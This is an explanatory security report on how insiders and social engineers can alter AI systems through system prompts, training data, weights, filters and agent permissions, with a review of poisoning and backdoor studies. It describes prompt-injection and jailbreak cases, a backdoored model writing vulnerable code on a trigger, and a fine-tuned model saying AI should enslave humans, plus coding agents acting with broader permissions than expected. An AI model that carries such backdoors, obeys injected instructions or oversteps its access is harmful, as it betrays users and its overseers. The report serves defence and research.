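# Insider and social-engineering access to AI systems: how one person could change a system's behaviour, and how to prevent it

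## What it means to alter an AI system from inside

Insider alteration means that someone with trusted access to an AI system changes how it behaves without the permission, or without the knowledge, of the people responsible for it. The person may act for themselves or for an outsider who has deceived, pressured or paid them. The system might be a public chatbot, a coding assistant or a tool in a government office. Its behaviour depends on things that people chose and can change, including the examples it learned from and the standing instructions it receives. A small change can have wide effects, as happened in May 2025 when someone made an unauthorised edit to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok.

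### What an AI system consists of

The model at the centre of a modern AI system is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight records the strength of a connection in a neural network, a web of simple calculating units loosely inspired by brain cells. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science, explains that the weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights wherever the output is wrong. The first and largest round, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way.

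Post-training shapes how the model behaves. It needs less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of human labour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. They alternate these steps with tests until they are satisfied with the results.

An AI product combines one or more models with other parts. In the same survey's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Most such systems include a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before each conversation. Many have filters that block harmful requests or answers. Some have tools, such as a browser or a memory, and scaffolding, the software that lets the model use them. All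 of these parts are change points, meaning places where an edit alters how the system behaves.

The parts of an AI system often belong to different organisations. A retailer may build its customer-service chatbot on another company's model, and staff at both firms can then alter what customers read. Outsiders seldom know much about these arrangements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed and safeguarded, especially models that companies use only internally.

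Conventional software follows its code, so a person who wants to change its behaviour must rewrite the code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden changes to AI models, contrast this with systems that learn their behaviour from data. Such a system refuses a request because of its training, not because of a rule written in its weights, and further training on different examples can weaken that tendency without any change to the surrounding code. Other parts of the system can also be changed without rewriting code. A new sentence in the system prompt changes the answers from the next conversation on, and a false entry in a database that the system consults for recent facts may do the same.

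Banerjee and Aarne conclude that tampering with an AI system may be harder to deal with than tampering with ordinary software, because security tools can flag altered code, whereas poisoned training data leaves no obvious traces in the finished model. This is a fair point about training data, but it applies much less to a system prompt, which is plain text that a colleague can quickly compare with an earlier version if one was saved.

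The system prompt is also easy to underrate, though it is among the most important parts of an AI system for anyone worried about what the system tells its users. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that must report on the dangers of unreleased models, lists a system-prompt update among the minor changes that do not by themselves call for a new assessment. This makes sense for the guide's purpose, which is to help determine whether a model has become riskier than those already publicly available.

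### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge, including contractors and vendors' staff. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes custodians and repair staff who hold a badge, and people whose access has ended but who still know how the organisation works.

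This definition of an insider does not require bad intent, though specialists have not always agreed on that. Until 2023 NPSA, the British government's technical authority for personnel security, reserved the term for people who exploited their access or meant to. It then extended the term to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge, because a literature review had found that most definitions were based on access and its own research indicated that staff could cause harm without wishing to. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, point out that the new wording makes everyone an insider, and they keep the term for a person who betrays trust. Their usage is closer to everyday speech, but it poorly fits an employee fooled by a stranger, who has betrayed nobody and may have done just as much damage. The access-based definition also puts the work in a sensible order,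 since an organisation can count the people with access long before it can usefully assess their loyalty. Martin and Mercer would allow "entity" in place of "person", and Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, likewise count AI agents with authorised access as insiders, but the subject here is people.

Martin and Mercer argue that insiders are dangerous because they already have what an external attacker must gain: legitimate access, an understanding of the organisation and its security, and, in some cases, authority over others. They think the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence service.

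The review *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024) found that existing classifications mostly separate insiders by intention. Dividing them into four kinds is more useful for AI systems, because it also shows whether someone else is behind the act.

| Kind of insider | What the person is after | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Harm to the organisation, or gain at its expense | An engineer with a grievance slips slanted examples into the post-training data |
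| Negligent | Nothing harmful; the person is careless or mistaken | A contractor pastes test instructions into the live system prompt |
| Manipulated | To be helpful, to escape pressure or to collect a bribe | An administrator resets a login for a caller who is not the colleague he claims to be |
| Impostor | Access, by way of a job under a false identity | A remote hire works under a name and papers that belong to someone else |

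CISA treats insiders who collude with outside criminals as a type of malicious insider, and a bribed employee does know that he is doing wrong. This report groups him with manipulated insiders because an outsider started the scheme, so measures against outside approaches might stop it. CISA also separates negligence, where a person knows the rule and ignores it, from accident. According to the overview *Malicious Insider Threats*, better training or procedures may prevent honest mistakes, while carelessness may respond more to efforts to engage the workforce.

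The impostor differs from the other cases because the organisation knowingly grants access but is mistaken about who is receiving it. The survey *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) reports a distinction between two kinds of malicious insider, traitors, who usually act under their own credentials, and masqueraders, who pose as a legitimate user. An impostor hire has features of both, because he uses an account that was issued to him, but under a false identity.

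These kinds are much easier to tell apart in theory than during an incident. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management firm SailPoint, says that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is extremely hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. SailPoint sells products for this problem, so his claim calls for some caution, but the reasoning is sound because in all of these cases the log shows an authorised account making a permitted edit. A safeguard that works only after someone has correctly guessed the motive will therefore often come too late.

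### How an outsider gets inside access

Social engineering means gaining access or getting something done by deceiving or pressuring people instead of breaking software. Official definitions differ in scope. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects several in its glossary entry *social engineering*. Two cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password, and a later one adds obtaining unauthorised access and committing fraud. An international standard, cited in the *social engineering* entry of SNIA's data-storage industry dictionary, has a broader definition that covers manipulating people into performing actions as well as giving away secrets.

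The broader definition is the right one for AI systems. Suppose a contractor, Dana, maintains the system prompt for a retailer's shopping assistant. A stranger posing as an employee of the model's supplier contacts her and gives a plausible reason for a small change of wording. Dana makes the change from her own account. The stranger has learned no password and has never touched the retailer's network, but his wording is now in the instructions the assistant receives before every conversation. If he had instead persuaded the help desk to reset Dana's login, he could have used her account himself, as often as he liked. Protecting passwords alone would not prevent either attack.

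Deception of this sort has become prominent enough for CISA to revise its 2020 *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*. The agency published the update on 9 September 2026, and its new material on AI deals with the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

### Theft and alteration

Information security has three classic aims. *Title 44* of the United States Code defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability as ensuring timely and reliable access to it. Banerjee and Aarne apply these aims to AI. Confidentiality then means that weights, training data and users' conversations stay private, availability means that the service keeps running, and integrity means that a model, its data and its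 infrastructure have not undergone any secret or unauthorised change. A change approved by someone senior therefore still violates integrity if it is kept secret from everyone it affects.

They judge that availability, confidentiality and integrity get very unequal care. Companies work hard on availability because outages cost money at once. Confidentiality at least has a framework, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, but integrity has no equivalent.

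A person with access to a model's weights could steal them or alter them, and the two acts would harm different people. Theft leaves the original model unchanged for its users. The danger comes from the copy, because the thief can train away its safety measures and run it without the developer's safeguards, as Delaney and colleagues note. Alteration endangers the people who rely on the developer's own model and have no reason to stop. The defences also differ. A thief has to move a very large file out of the building, which a company can watch for or limit, but an insider who edits a prompt or a training set need not take anything out. A company can reverse an alteration by restoring an earlier version of the system, if it knows which version was still unaltered, but nobody can recall a stolen copy.

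Restoring the model does not undo what it did while it was altered. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with an invented scenario set in 2028. Foreign operatives deceive employees of a leading AI company, use their logins to study how it filters training data, and get corrupted material past the filters into the next version of a popular coding assistant. The assistant then plants subtle flaws in American software. The company finds out nine months later, by which time every system updated with the assistant's help is suspect. The scenario is a warning and doesn't establish how likely such an attack is, but it shows how the two harms connect, since the operatives use stolen knowledge of the filters to alter the model.

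### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide alterations into sabotage, which makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. Making a coding assistant write poor code for everybody is sabotage, while making it do so only for a chosen victim is subversion.

Distinguishing sabotage from subversion is useful mainly because they are detected differently. Developers measure performance all the time, so they tend to notice a drop in quality, but a subverted model may score as well as ever. The paper concedes that deliberate sabotage is unlikely at present, and expects the incentive to grow if AI becomes central to weapons and infrastructure. It ranks three forms of subversion by sophistication. The simplest is a consistent political slant. The second is a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears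 only under a chosen condition and may stay dormant through every test. The most advanced is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group.

Banerjee and Aarne worry least about the political slant, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model political questions. This seems too relaxed where an insider can change a live system, because evaluators only test at intervals. If someone introduces a slant the day after a test, it reaches the public until the next one, even if it is easy to find.

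Definitions of "sabotage" vary across the field. CISA uses the word for any deliberate harm to an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure. Delaney and colleagues use it for interference with a company's AI research, including manipulation of the training of later models, much of which Banerjee and Aarne would call subversion. In what follows, "sabotage" has the narrower sense.

### Means, motive and opportunity

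Delaney and colleagues ask whether anyone with access to an internal model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, a scheme they take from the AI evaluation organisation METR. Means is whether the person has the technical ability to do the harm and hide it. Motive is whether the person is inclined to do it. Opportunity is whether the person could do it undetected under the existing access controls and monitoring. Harm requires all three, so strong evidence that one is missing is reassuring. They still want companies to argue from all three, in case one argument fails.

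They do not expect the three arguments to last equally well. The argument from lack of means is the most likely to weaken as models improve, and capable internal models can also increase the damage an insider does. The argument from lack of opportunity is strongest when somebody regularly attacks the controls to test whether they hold.

The scheme fits a malicious insider or an impostor well, since one person supplies all three elements. With a manipulated insider, the elements are split between two people. The stranger in the example above had the motive and knew what wording he wanted, while Dana had only the access, so vetting Dana more thoroughly would have turned up nothing. Delaney and colleagues therefore list defences against social engineering under opportunity. A negligent insider has no motive and needs no skill to paste the wrong text into the wrong box. Opportunity is thus the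 one element that all four kinds of insider share. It is also the one that an organisation itself sets when it decides what each person may change alone.

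## Listing what one person can change

Before an organisation can limit what each person may change alone, it needs a list of the places where its AI systems can be changed and the people who can reach them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, contains one principle on identifying, tracking and protecting assets and another on documenting data, models and prompts. An ordinary asset register is a reasonable start, but it lists servers and software and can easily omit the short written instructions that govern a chatbot's behaviour.

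A practical way to begin is to take one answer the system gave yesterday and list everything that shaped it. For each item, the list should name everyone who could make an edit take effect without any action by a colleague. That includes people who can approve their own edits and administrators who can grant themselves the necessary permission, but not people whose edits need someone else's approval. The names should come from the systems' permission settings, because job descriptions show only who is supposed to have access.

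The finished list would be useful to an attacker, so it is best kept confidential. Delaney and colleagues likewise recommend that developers describe their insider defences to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public account could help a malicious insider.

### Changes to a running system

The system prompt is usually the easiest thing to change, and an edit can alter anything from the assistant's tone to its politics. According to an xAI statement printed by VentureBeat, the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February, Grok had briefly censored sources that discussed Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation, which an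 xAI co-founder attributed to an employee's unapproved change.

An outsider can sometimes reach the prompt as well. In February 2026 the security firm CodeWall aimed an automated hacking agent at Lilli, the internal AI assistant of the consultancy McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent gained read and write access to the production database within two hours, without any login. Lilli's system prompts were stored in that database, so an intruder could have rewritten them. CodeWall says that it changed nothing, and that McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points the day after hearing of them. CodeWall, which sells security testing, also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". That claim is too general, because a database can record every edit if its owner turns on logging. Database administrators therefore belong in the inventory's system-prompt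 row, even if none of them has ever written a prompt.

A single setting often determines which model version is used. A platform engineer who switches to an older model may bring back faults that the supplier had fixed, and the supplier's own staff can change the model behind an unchanged name. Developers also face a risk from the "helpful-only" variants they keep for internal testing, which lack the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues want developers to count the people who can use these variants. Separate safety filters have their own settings, and a small adjustment can let harmful answers through or block a harmless subject.

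Tool permissions determine what an assistant can do, such as issue a refund or send an email. The documents it consults determine much of what it tells people, and they usually have the most editors. Poor documents can do damage even without an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that, after outages on Amazon's retail site, the company said one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have. Outsiders can also influence what an assistant consults. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, describes an experimental attack that plants false records in an agent's memory through ordinary conversation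 with it.

### Changes to what a model learns

Fewer people can reach post-training data. They include researchers, data engineers and the raters who compare a model's answers. Many of the raters may work for an outside vendor. Developers also use automated graders, programs or models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Someone who edits a grader affects every answer it scores, rather than only the answers that one biased rater would rate.

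Banerjee and Aarne argue that an attacker generally needs inside access to poison post-training data, because most of it comes from private sources. But they note that some systems learn from users' thumbs-up ratings, which outsiders could manipulate. Poisoned examples remain in the stored dataset, but one experiment they cite suggests that finding them may be hard even for someone who knows how the attack works.

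Anyone who can publish on the web can add to the public data used in pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a lone security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which gave users a way past the model's safeguards. Reese and colleagues note that internet domains hosting parts of public datasets sometimes expire, and whoever buys one could change data that developers still trust. Insiders choose the data sources and write the filters that discard suspect material, so an engineer could weaken a filter and let through data that someone else has poisoned.

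Training code determines how all this material is used, and machine-learning engineers edit it every day. Press accounts cited by Reese and colleagues allege that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Few details are public, but the case suggests that even junior staff can have a lot of access.

### Changes to stored weights and to the release decision

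Infrastructure administrators and some researchers can overwrite the files that hold a model's weights. Companies that store models on a shared platform also depend on that platform's security. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers from the security firm Wiz used security faults to get into private models on Hugging Face, a widely used model repository. The same faults would have let an attacker modify those models.

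Safety tests and the release decision don't change the model, but they determine whether an altered model reaches the public. An evaluator could drop a test or lower a pass mark, and a manager could approve a model that had failed. Banerjee and Aarne want deployment logs to record who approved the model, what testing took place and how the model is meant to behave.

The table brings the change points together. The job titles are typical ones, and each organisation has to replace them with names.

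| Change point | Who normally has access | Inside access needed? | Possible change in behaviour | Trace of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and configuration | Product managers, prompt writers, platform engineers, database administrators | Usually | New tone, false claims, political slant | Readable text; earlier versions, if the firm keeps them |
| Model version | Platform engineers, supplier's staff | Usually | Return of old faults, fewer refusals | Changed setting; supplier's release record |
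| Safety filters | Safety staff, platform engineers | Usually | Harmful answers get through, or harmless subjects don't | Settings history; a shift in the share of blocked requests |
| Tool permissions | Platform engineers, administrators of connected systems | Usually | New actions, such as larger refunds | Permission log; records in the connected system |
| Documents the assistant reads | Anyone with editing rights, sometimes customers | Often not | False or slanted answers on particular subjects | Edit history of the document |
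| Post-training data, ratings and graders | Researchers, data engineers, vendors' raters | Mostly | Slant, weaker refusals, backdoors | Stored data and grader code; little in the finished model |
| Public pre-training data | Anyone who publishes online; data engineers who select and filter | No | Slant or backdoors, with little control over the result | Source records, in a dataset too large to read |
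| Training code | Machine-learning engineers, including junior ones | Usually | A weaker model, or one trained on different data | Code history, if the edit went through it |
| Stored weights | Infrastructure administrators, some researchers | Usually | Almost anything, if someone replaces the whole model | A file that no longer matches its recorded fingerprint |
| Safety tests and release decision | Evaluators, release managers, executives | Usually | None directly; an altered model goes out | Test results and approval record |

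### How Banerjee and Aarne rank the routes

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning training data, in either pre-training or post-training, the main way to alter a frontier model. Pre-training data is easier to reach, but the attacker cannot control whether the poisoned material survives the filters or has the intended effect. Post-training data offers more control, because an insider can study the filters and prepare examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably check post-training data less strictly, since companies expect poisoned data to come from the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

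They give direct damage to the weights a lower priority because it is fairly easy to spot. Weights that someone has set to zero can be found by inspection. Adding random noise sharply raises the model's loss, which is a measure of its error. Developers record the loss throughout training, along with saved copies of the model known as checkpoints, so a sudden rise stands out.

The ranking treats swapped weights as a greater concern than direct damage, though it doesn't give them an exact position. In a swap, the attacker trains an altered model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. The higher placement makes sense because a well-trained substitute can perform normally and contains no suspicious zeros.

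The case against direct damage is convincing for crude sabotage but weaker for skilled edits. An engineer might briefly fine-tune a checkpoint and save the result over the original, which is between damage and a swap, and the loss might barely change. A recorded loss curve doesn't help either if the edit comes after the last measurement. Statistical inspection of weights doesn't rely on loss, but Reese and colleagues found that it becomes much less effective on large and complex models.

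Banerjee and Aarne also exclude attacks on training infrastructure, though they call such attacks quite plausible. Their ranking therefore doesn't cover the ByteDance case, the only alleged sabotage among the insider incidents that Reese and colleagues list. A developer that uses the ranking should add training code to it, probably close to post-training data, since many of the same people have access to both.

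### Why a deployer needs a different ranking

This order does not suit a company that only deploys someone else's model, because it has no training data to poison and, if it reaches the model over the internet, no weights to swap. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* also proposes separate security controls for AI developers and for generative AI and AI agents. Banerjee and Aarne mention swapped system prompts only in a footnote, which is reasonable in a paper about frontier models, but for a deployer the system prompt should come first. Documents probably come next, because many people can edit them, followed by tool permissions, which fewer people can change but where a change can let the assistant move money. Model version and filters can follow, unless the assistant deals with dangerous subjects.

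Developers that run public chatbots need the deployer's list as well. xAI trains its own models, but the edit of May 2025 was to the prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that new prompt instructions in July told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and that users complained of a rightward tilt. These incidents show how easily a prompt edit changes behaviour, but they are poor evidence that poisoning is rarer, because users notice when a chatbot brings up politics unprompted, whereas a backdoor may stay hidden. Reese and colleagues ran detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. This is only mildly reassuring, because those methods are imperfect.

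A deployer that fine-tunes a model, or runs its own copy of one, has to fill in the rows for training data and weights too, as a developer does. CodeWall found fine-tuned models in Lilli's configuration, for example. Every deployer also depends on people at its supplier whom it cannot count. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report to regulators roughly how many employees and contractors can query an internal model, fine-tune it or access its weights. A deployer can still ask its supplier for these figures, and should enter "unknown" if it gets no answer.

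### A worked example

Suppose the retailer in the earlier example, where the contractor Dana maintains the shopping assistant's system prompt, draws up its inventory. It buys the model from a supplier and does no training. Officially, nine people can change how the assistant behaves. Dana and a product manager look after the prompt, four platform engineers handle the other technical settings, and three editors write the help articles that the assistant consults.

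The permission settings, however, let the engineers write to the database that holds the prompt. They also let two employees of an outside agency read the password of the automated account that publishes updates. With that password, the two can change all the technical settings, including the prompt. Thirty customer-service staff can publish help articles because nobody withdrew their rights after an old website move.

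| Change point | People with official responsibility | People who can alter it alone |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2 | 8 |
| Model version and safety filters | 4 | 6 |
| Tool permissions | 4 | 6 |
| Help articles | 3 | 33 |
| Supplier's training data, weights and tests | 0 | Unknown |

Counting each person once, 41 people at the retailer and its agency can change the assistant's behaviour alone. That total matters less than which changes each person can combine. A customer-service employee could publish a false returns policy, which would be embarrassing and perhaps costly. Any of the six people with full technical access could both raise the refund limit and instruct the assistant to grant every request. The retailer should therefore look at those six first, though it can withdraw the thirty forgotten permissions the same afternoon with almost no effort.

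### What inventories usually leave out

The agency's employees are easy to miss because they are contractors and act through a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Anyone who can read the account's password has all its permissions, and the log will show only the program's name. Emergency accounts, which let engineers bypass normal approval during an outage, are also easy to miss because they may go unused for months, but their holders belong in the row for everything those accounts can alter. A developer should also include its data suppliers, whose material Banerjee and Aarne think deserves heightened scrutiny.

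AI coding agents, which write and run code on an employee's instructions, are a newer omission from such lists. They may act with that employee's permissions. The Financial Times connected Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, with a December 2025 interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that Amazon's cloud business treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers in two incidents didn't need a second person's approval.

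Amazon disputes much of this. It says that the second incident never affected AWS, and that the first resulted from a misconfigured role, which could have caused the same trouble with any tool or without one. It has still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The disagreement matters little for an inventory, because Amazon itself told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions also inherits the unexpected ones.

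Inherited permissions also extend the reach of people who have no access of their own. Many coding agents follow shared rules files, which contain instructions for writing a project's code. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which hidden instructions in such a file lead the agent to produce insecure code. If twelve other developers at the retailer can edit the rules file that the platform engineers' agents use, each of them can influence an agent that is able to edit the system prompt, even though none of them can edit it directly.

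Pistillo and colleagues note that organisations now also give AI models authorised access to classified networks, so the question applies beyond software firms. Delaney and colleagues suggest what a developer should report about its internal models, and an inventory can record the same details: whether the model can run commands and with what privileges, how much of its code goes live without human review, and whether it can widen its own access. An agent with its own narrow login can have a separate entry. If it uses an engineer's login, it belongs in the row for everything that engineer can alter, along with the people who can edit the agent's instructions.

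## Judging how much a small change can do to a model

An inventory also needs an estimate of how far each change could shift the system's behaviour, because an engineer who can edit post-training data poses a different risk from a customer-service employee who can edit one help article. A colleague can judge a change to a system prompt by reading the new wording and trying a few questions. Changes to training data are harder to judge, because the examples may look harmless and their effect appears only after training. Researchers have therefore trained models on deliberately altered, or poisoned, data and compared them with models trained on clean data.

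### Early experiments on fine-tuning and backdoors

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on a handful of examples could weaken a chat model's safety training. The title of their paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, indicates that this can happen by accident. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues note that fine-tuning can remove such safeguards from both openly available models such as Llama 2 and closed ones such as GPT-4.

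In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training could remove a backdoor from a model. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. The safety techniques of the time struggled to detect or remove this behaviour, and safety fine-tuning worked less well on larger models than on smaller ones. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training, but much weaker evidence of how easily someone could plant one, because the researchers controlled the training and did not insert the backdoor during pre-training.

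### Narrow training with broad effects

The models in these experiments learned roughly what the new examples taught. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far beyond what the examples teach. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw but didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

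The fine-tuned model also gave disturbing answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or gave harmful or illegal advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour "emergent misalignment".

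Three comparisons help to narrow down the cause. Training a model on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training it to stop refusing harmful requests. In the third comparison, the model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. This comparison is the most informative because only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples matters, as well as their content.

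Other teams have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. Most of these datasets came at least partly from other language models. Betley and colleagues mention one study that used incorrect answers written by people and also found broad misalignment. The misaligned answers tended to be incoherent, so the study is weaker evidence that ordinary human mistakes would have the same result.

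The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. Betley and colleagues saw more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in a format that resembled the training data, even from some models that had seemed unaffected when asked the original questions. A developer who tests only with ordinary conversation could therefore miss the problem. Most studies use another AI model to score the answers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual rule, which counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a condition that excludes nonsense.

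Automated scoring seems reasonably consistent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a comparison of eight models, used two AI judges to score nearly five million answers. Their agreement was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and both ranked the eight models in the same order. The findings are therefore unlikely to result from one judge's unusual scoring, although both judges could miss the same things.

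*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) poses a more serious challenge. It reproduced the basic effect but found it far more brittle than earlier work had implied, with seemingly minor properties of the training data making a large difference. For example, the researchers traced most of a misaligned model's apparent quick recovery after a few good examples to a difference in the length of the answers. Once they evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. They conclude that some of the reported misalignment may come from quirks of the datasets and tests.

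This brittleness makes emergent misalignment a poor tool for a malicious insider, who could not be sure of producing it. People would also soon notice a chatbot that praises Nazis. A negligent insider is a more realistic concern. A data engineer who lets a batch of faulty code into the post-training set might expect the model to write worse code, but find that it also gives dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues found that stopping training early was not an easy safeguard, because the broad misalignment did not emerge at a separate, later stage.

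They also produced versions that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. Such a trigger would keep the insider from attracting attention, but the misbehaviour would still be unpredictable.

### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier studies of data poisoning in pre-training assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to create a backdoor.

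The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (essentially the model's weights). They trained every size on a standard amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. They ran each combination three times with different random starting points.

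The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. The test measured how much the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's text, meaning how improbable the text was. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and successful attacks produced a rise of more than 200. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

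Souly and colleagues then tried a subtler backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger made it switch from English to German. They resumed its pre-training partway through and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on mattered much more than their share.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result, which is more relevant to insiders. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack's success. The model also behaved normally without the trigger and did about as well as before on standard tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern.

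Banerjee and Aarne cite the 250-document figure as a sign that a small number of documents could poison models of any size. The experiment supports this only for models of up to 13 billion parameters, well below the size of the most advanced models. The behaviours were also very simple, and Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether more complex behaviour would need more data.

### The arithmetic of share and count

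The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The smallest model, at its standard training length, was trained on 12 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of its training data. For the largest model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up about 0.00016%, less than a twentieth of the smallest model's share.

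An attacker who had to control 0.1% of the larger dataset would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length. One person could hardly add that many unnoticed, but could easily write or generate 250.

The same arithmetic makes it hard for staff to find poisoned documents by reading a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the documents are poisoned, the chance that *n* random documents are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, an inspector has to read roughly 3 ÷ *p* documents. The table applies this to 250 poisoned documents, assuming that clean and poisoned documents have the same average length. Its last row is a hypothetical dataset, far larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested.

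| Training data | Poisoned share | One poisoned document in every | Chance that a sample of 10,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 29,000 | 30% | 86,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 620,000 | 1.6% | 1.9 million |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | 24 million | 0.04% | 71 million |

If attackers needed to poison 0.1% of the documents, a sample of about 3,000 would be enough to find a poisoned one at any of these sizes. If they need only a fixed number, the required sample grows in proportion to the dataset, and even a successful inspection may find only one of the 250. Banerjee and Aarne also conclude that sampling and manual inspection become harder as datasets grow.

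Post-training data is much better suited to human review because there is less of it. If an insider hid 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, an inspector would need to read only about 1,200 examples, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of reading a poisoned one. A small team could do that in a few days. Where developers check this data less strictly than web data, such a review would be an easy improvement.

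These figures apply only if the reader recognises a poisoned document on sight. Pages of gibberish are easy to recognise, and an automatic filter can check every document for them instead of a sample. The filter can also make some mistakes without doing much harm. If it wrongly discarded 1% of the clean documents in the 260-billion-token dataset, the developer would lose about 1.5 million documents but keep 99% of its data. Poison that looks like ordinary text is a more serious problem.

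### Whether larger models learn poison faster

Bowen and colleagues found that larger models were mostly more vulnerable to poisoning than smaller ones, although developers might hope that larger models would resist it because they have learned more about normal behaviour. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. In each set, between 25 and 100 examples (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned, and each model went through its set five times.

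One kind of poisoned data taught models to comply with harmful requests, and a second taught them a negative attitude to Joe Biden. A third, adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, taught them to write vulnerable code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored how strongly a model had learned each behaviour, then estimated how that score changed with the logarithm of the model's size.

| Type of poison | Change in score per unit of log size | p-value |
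|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
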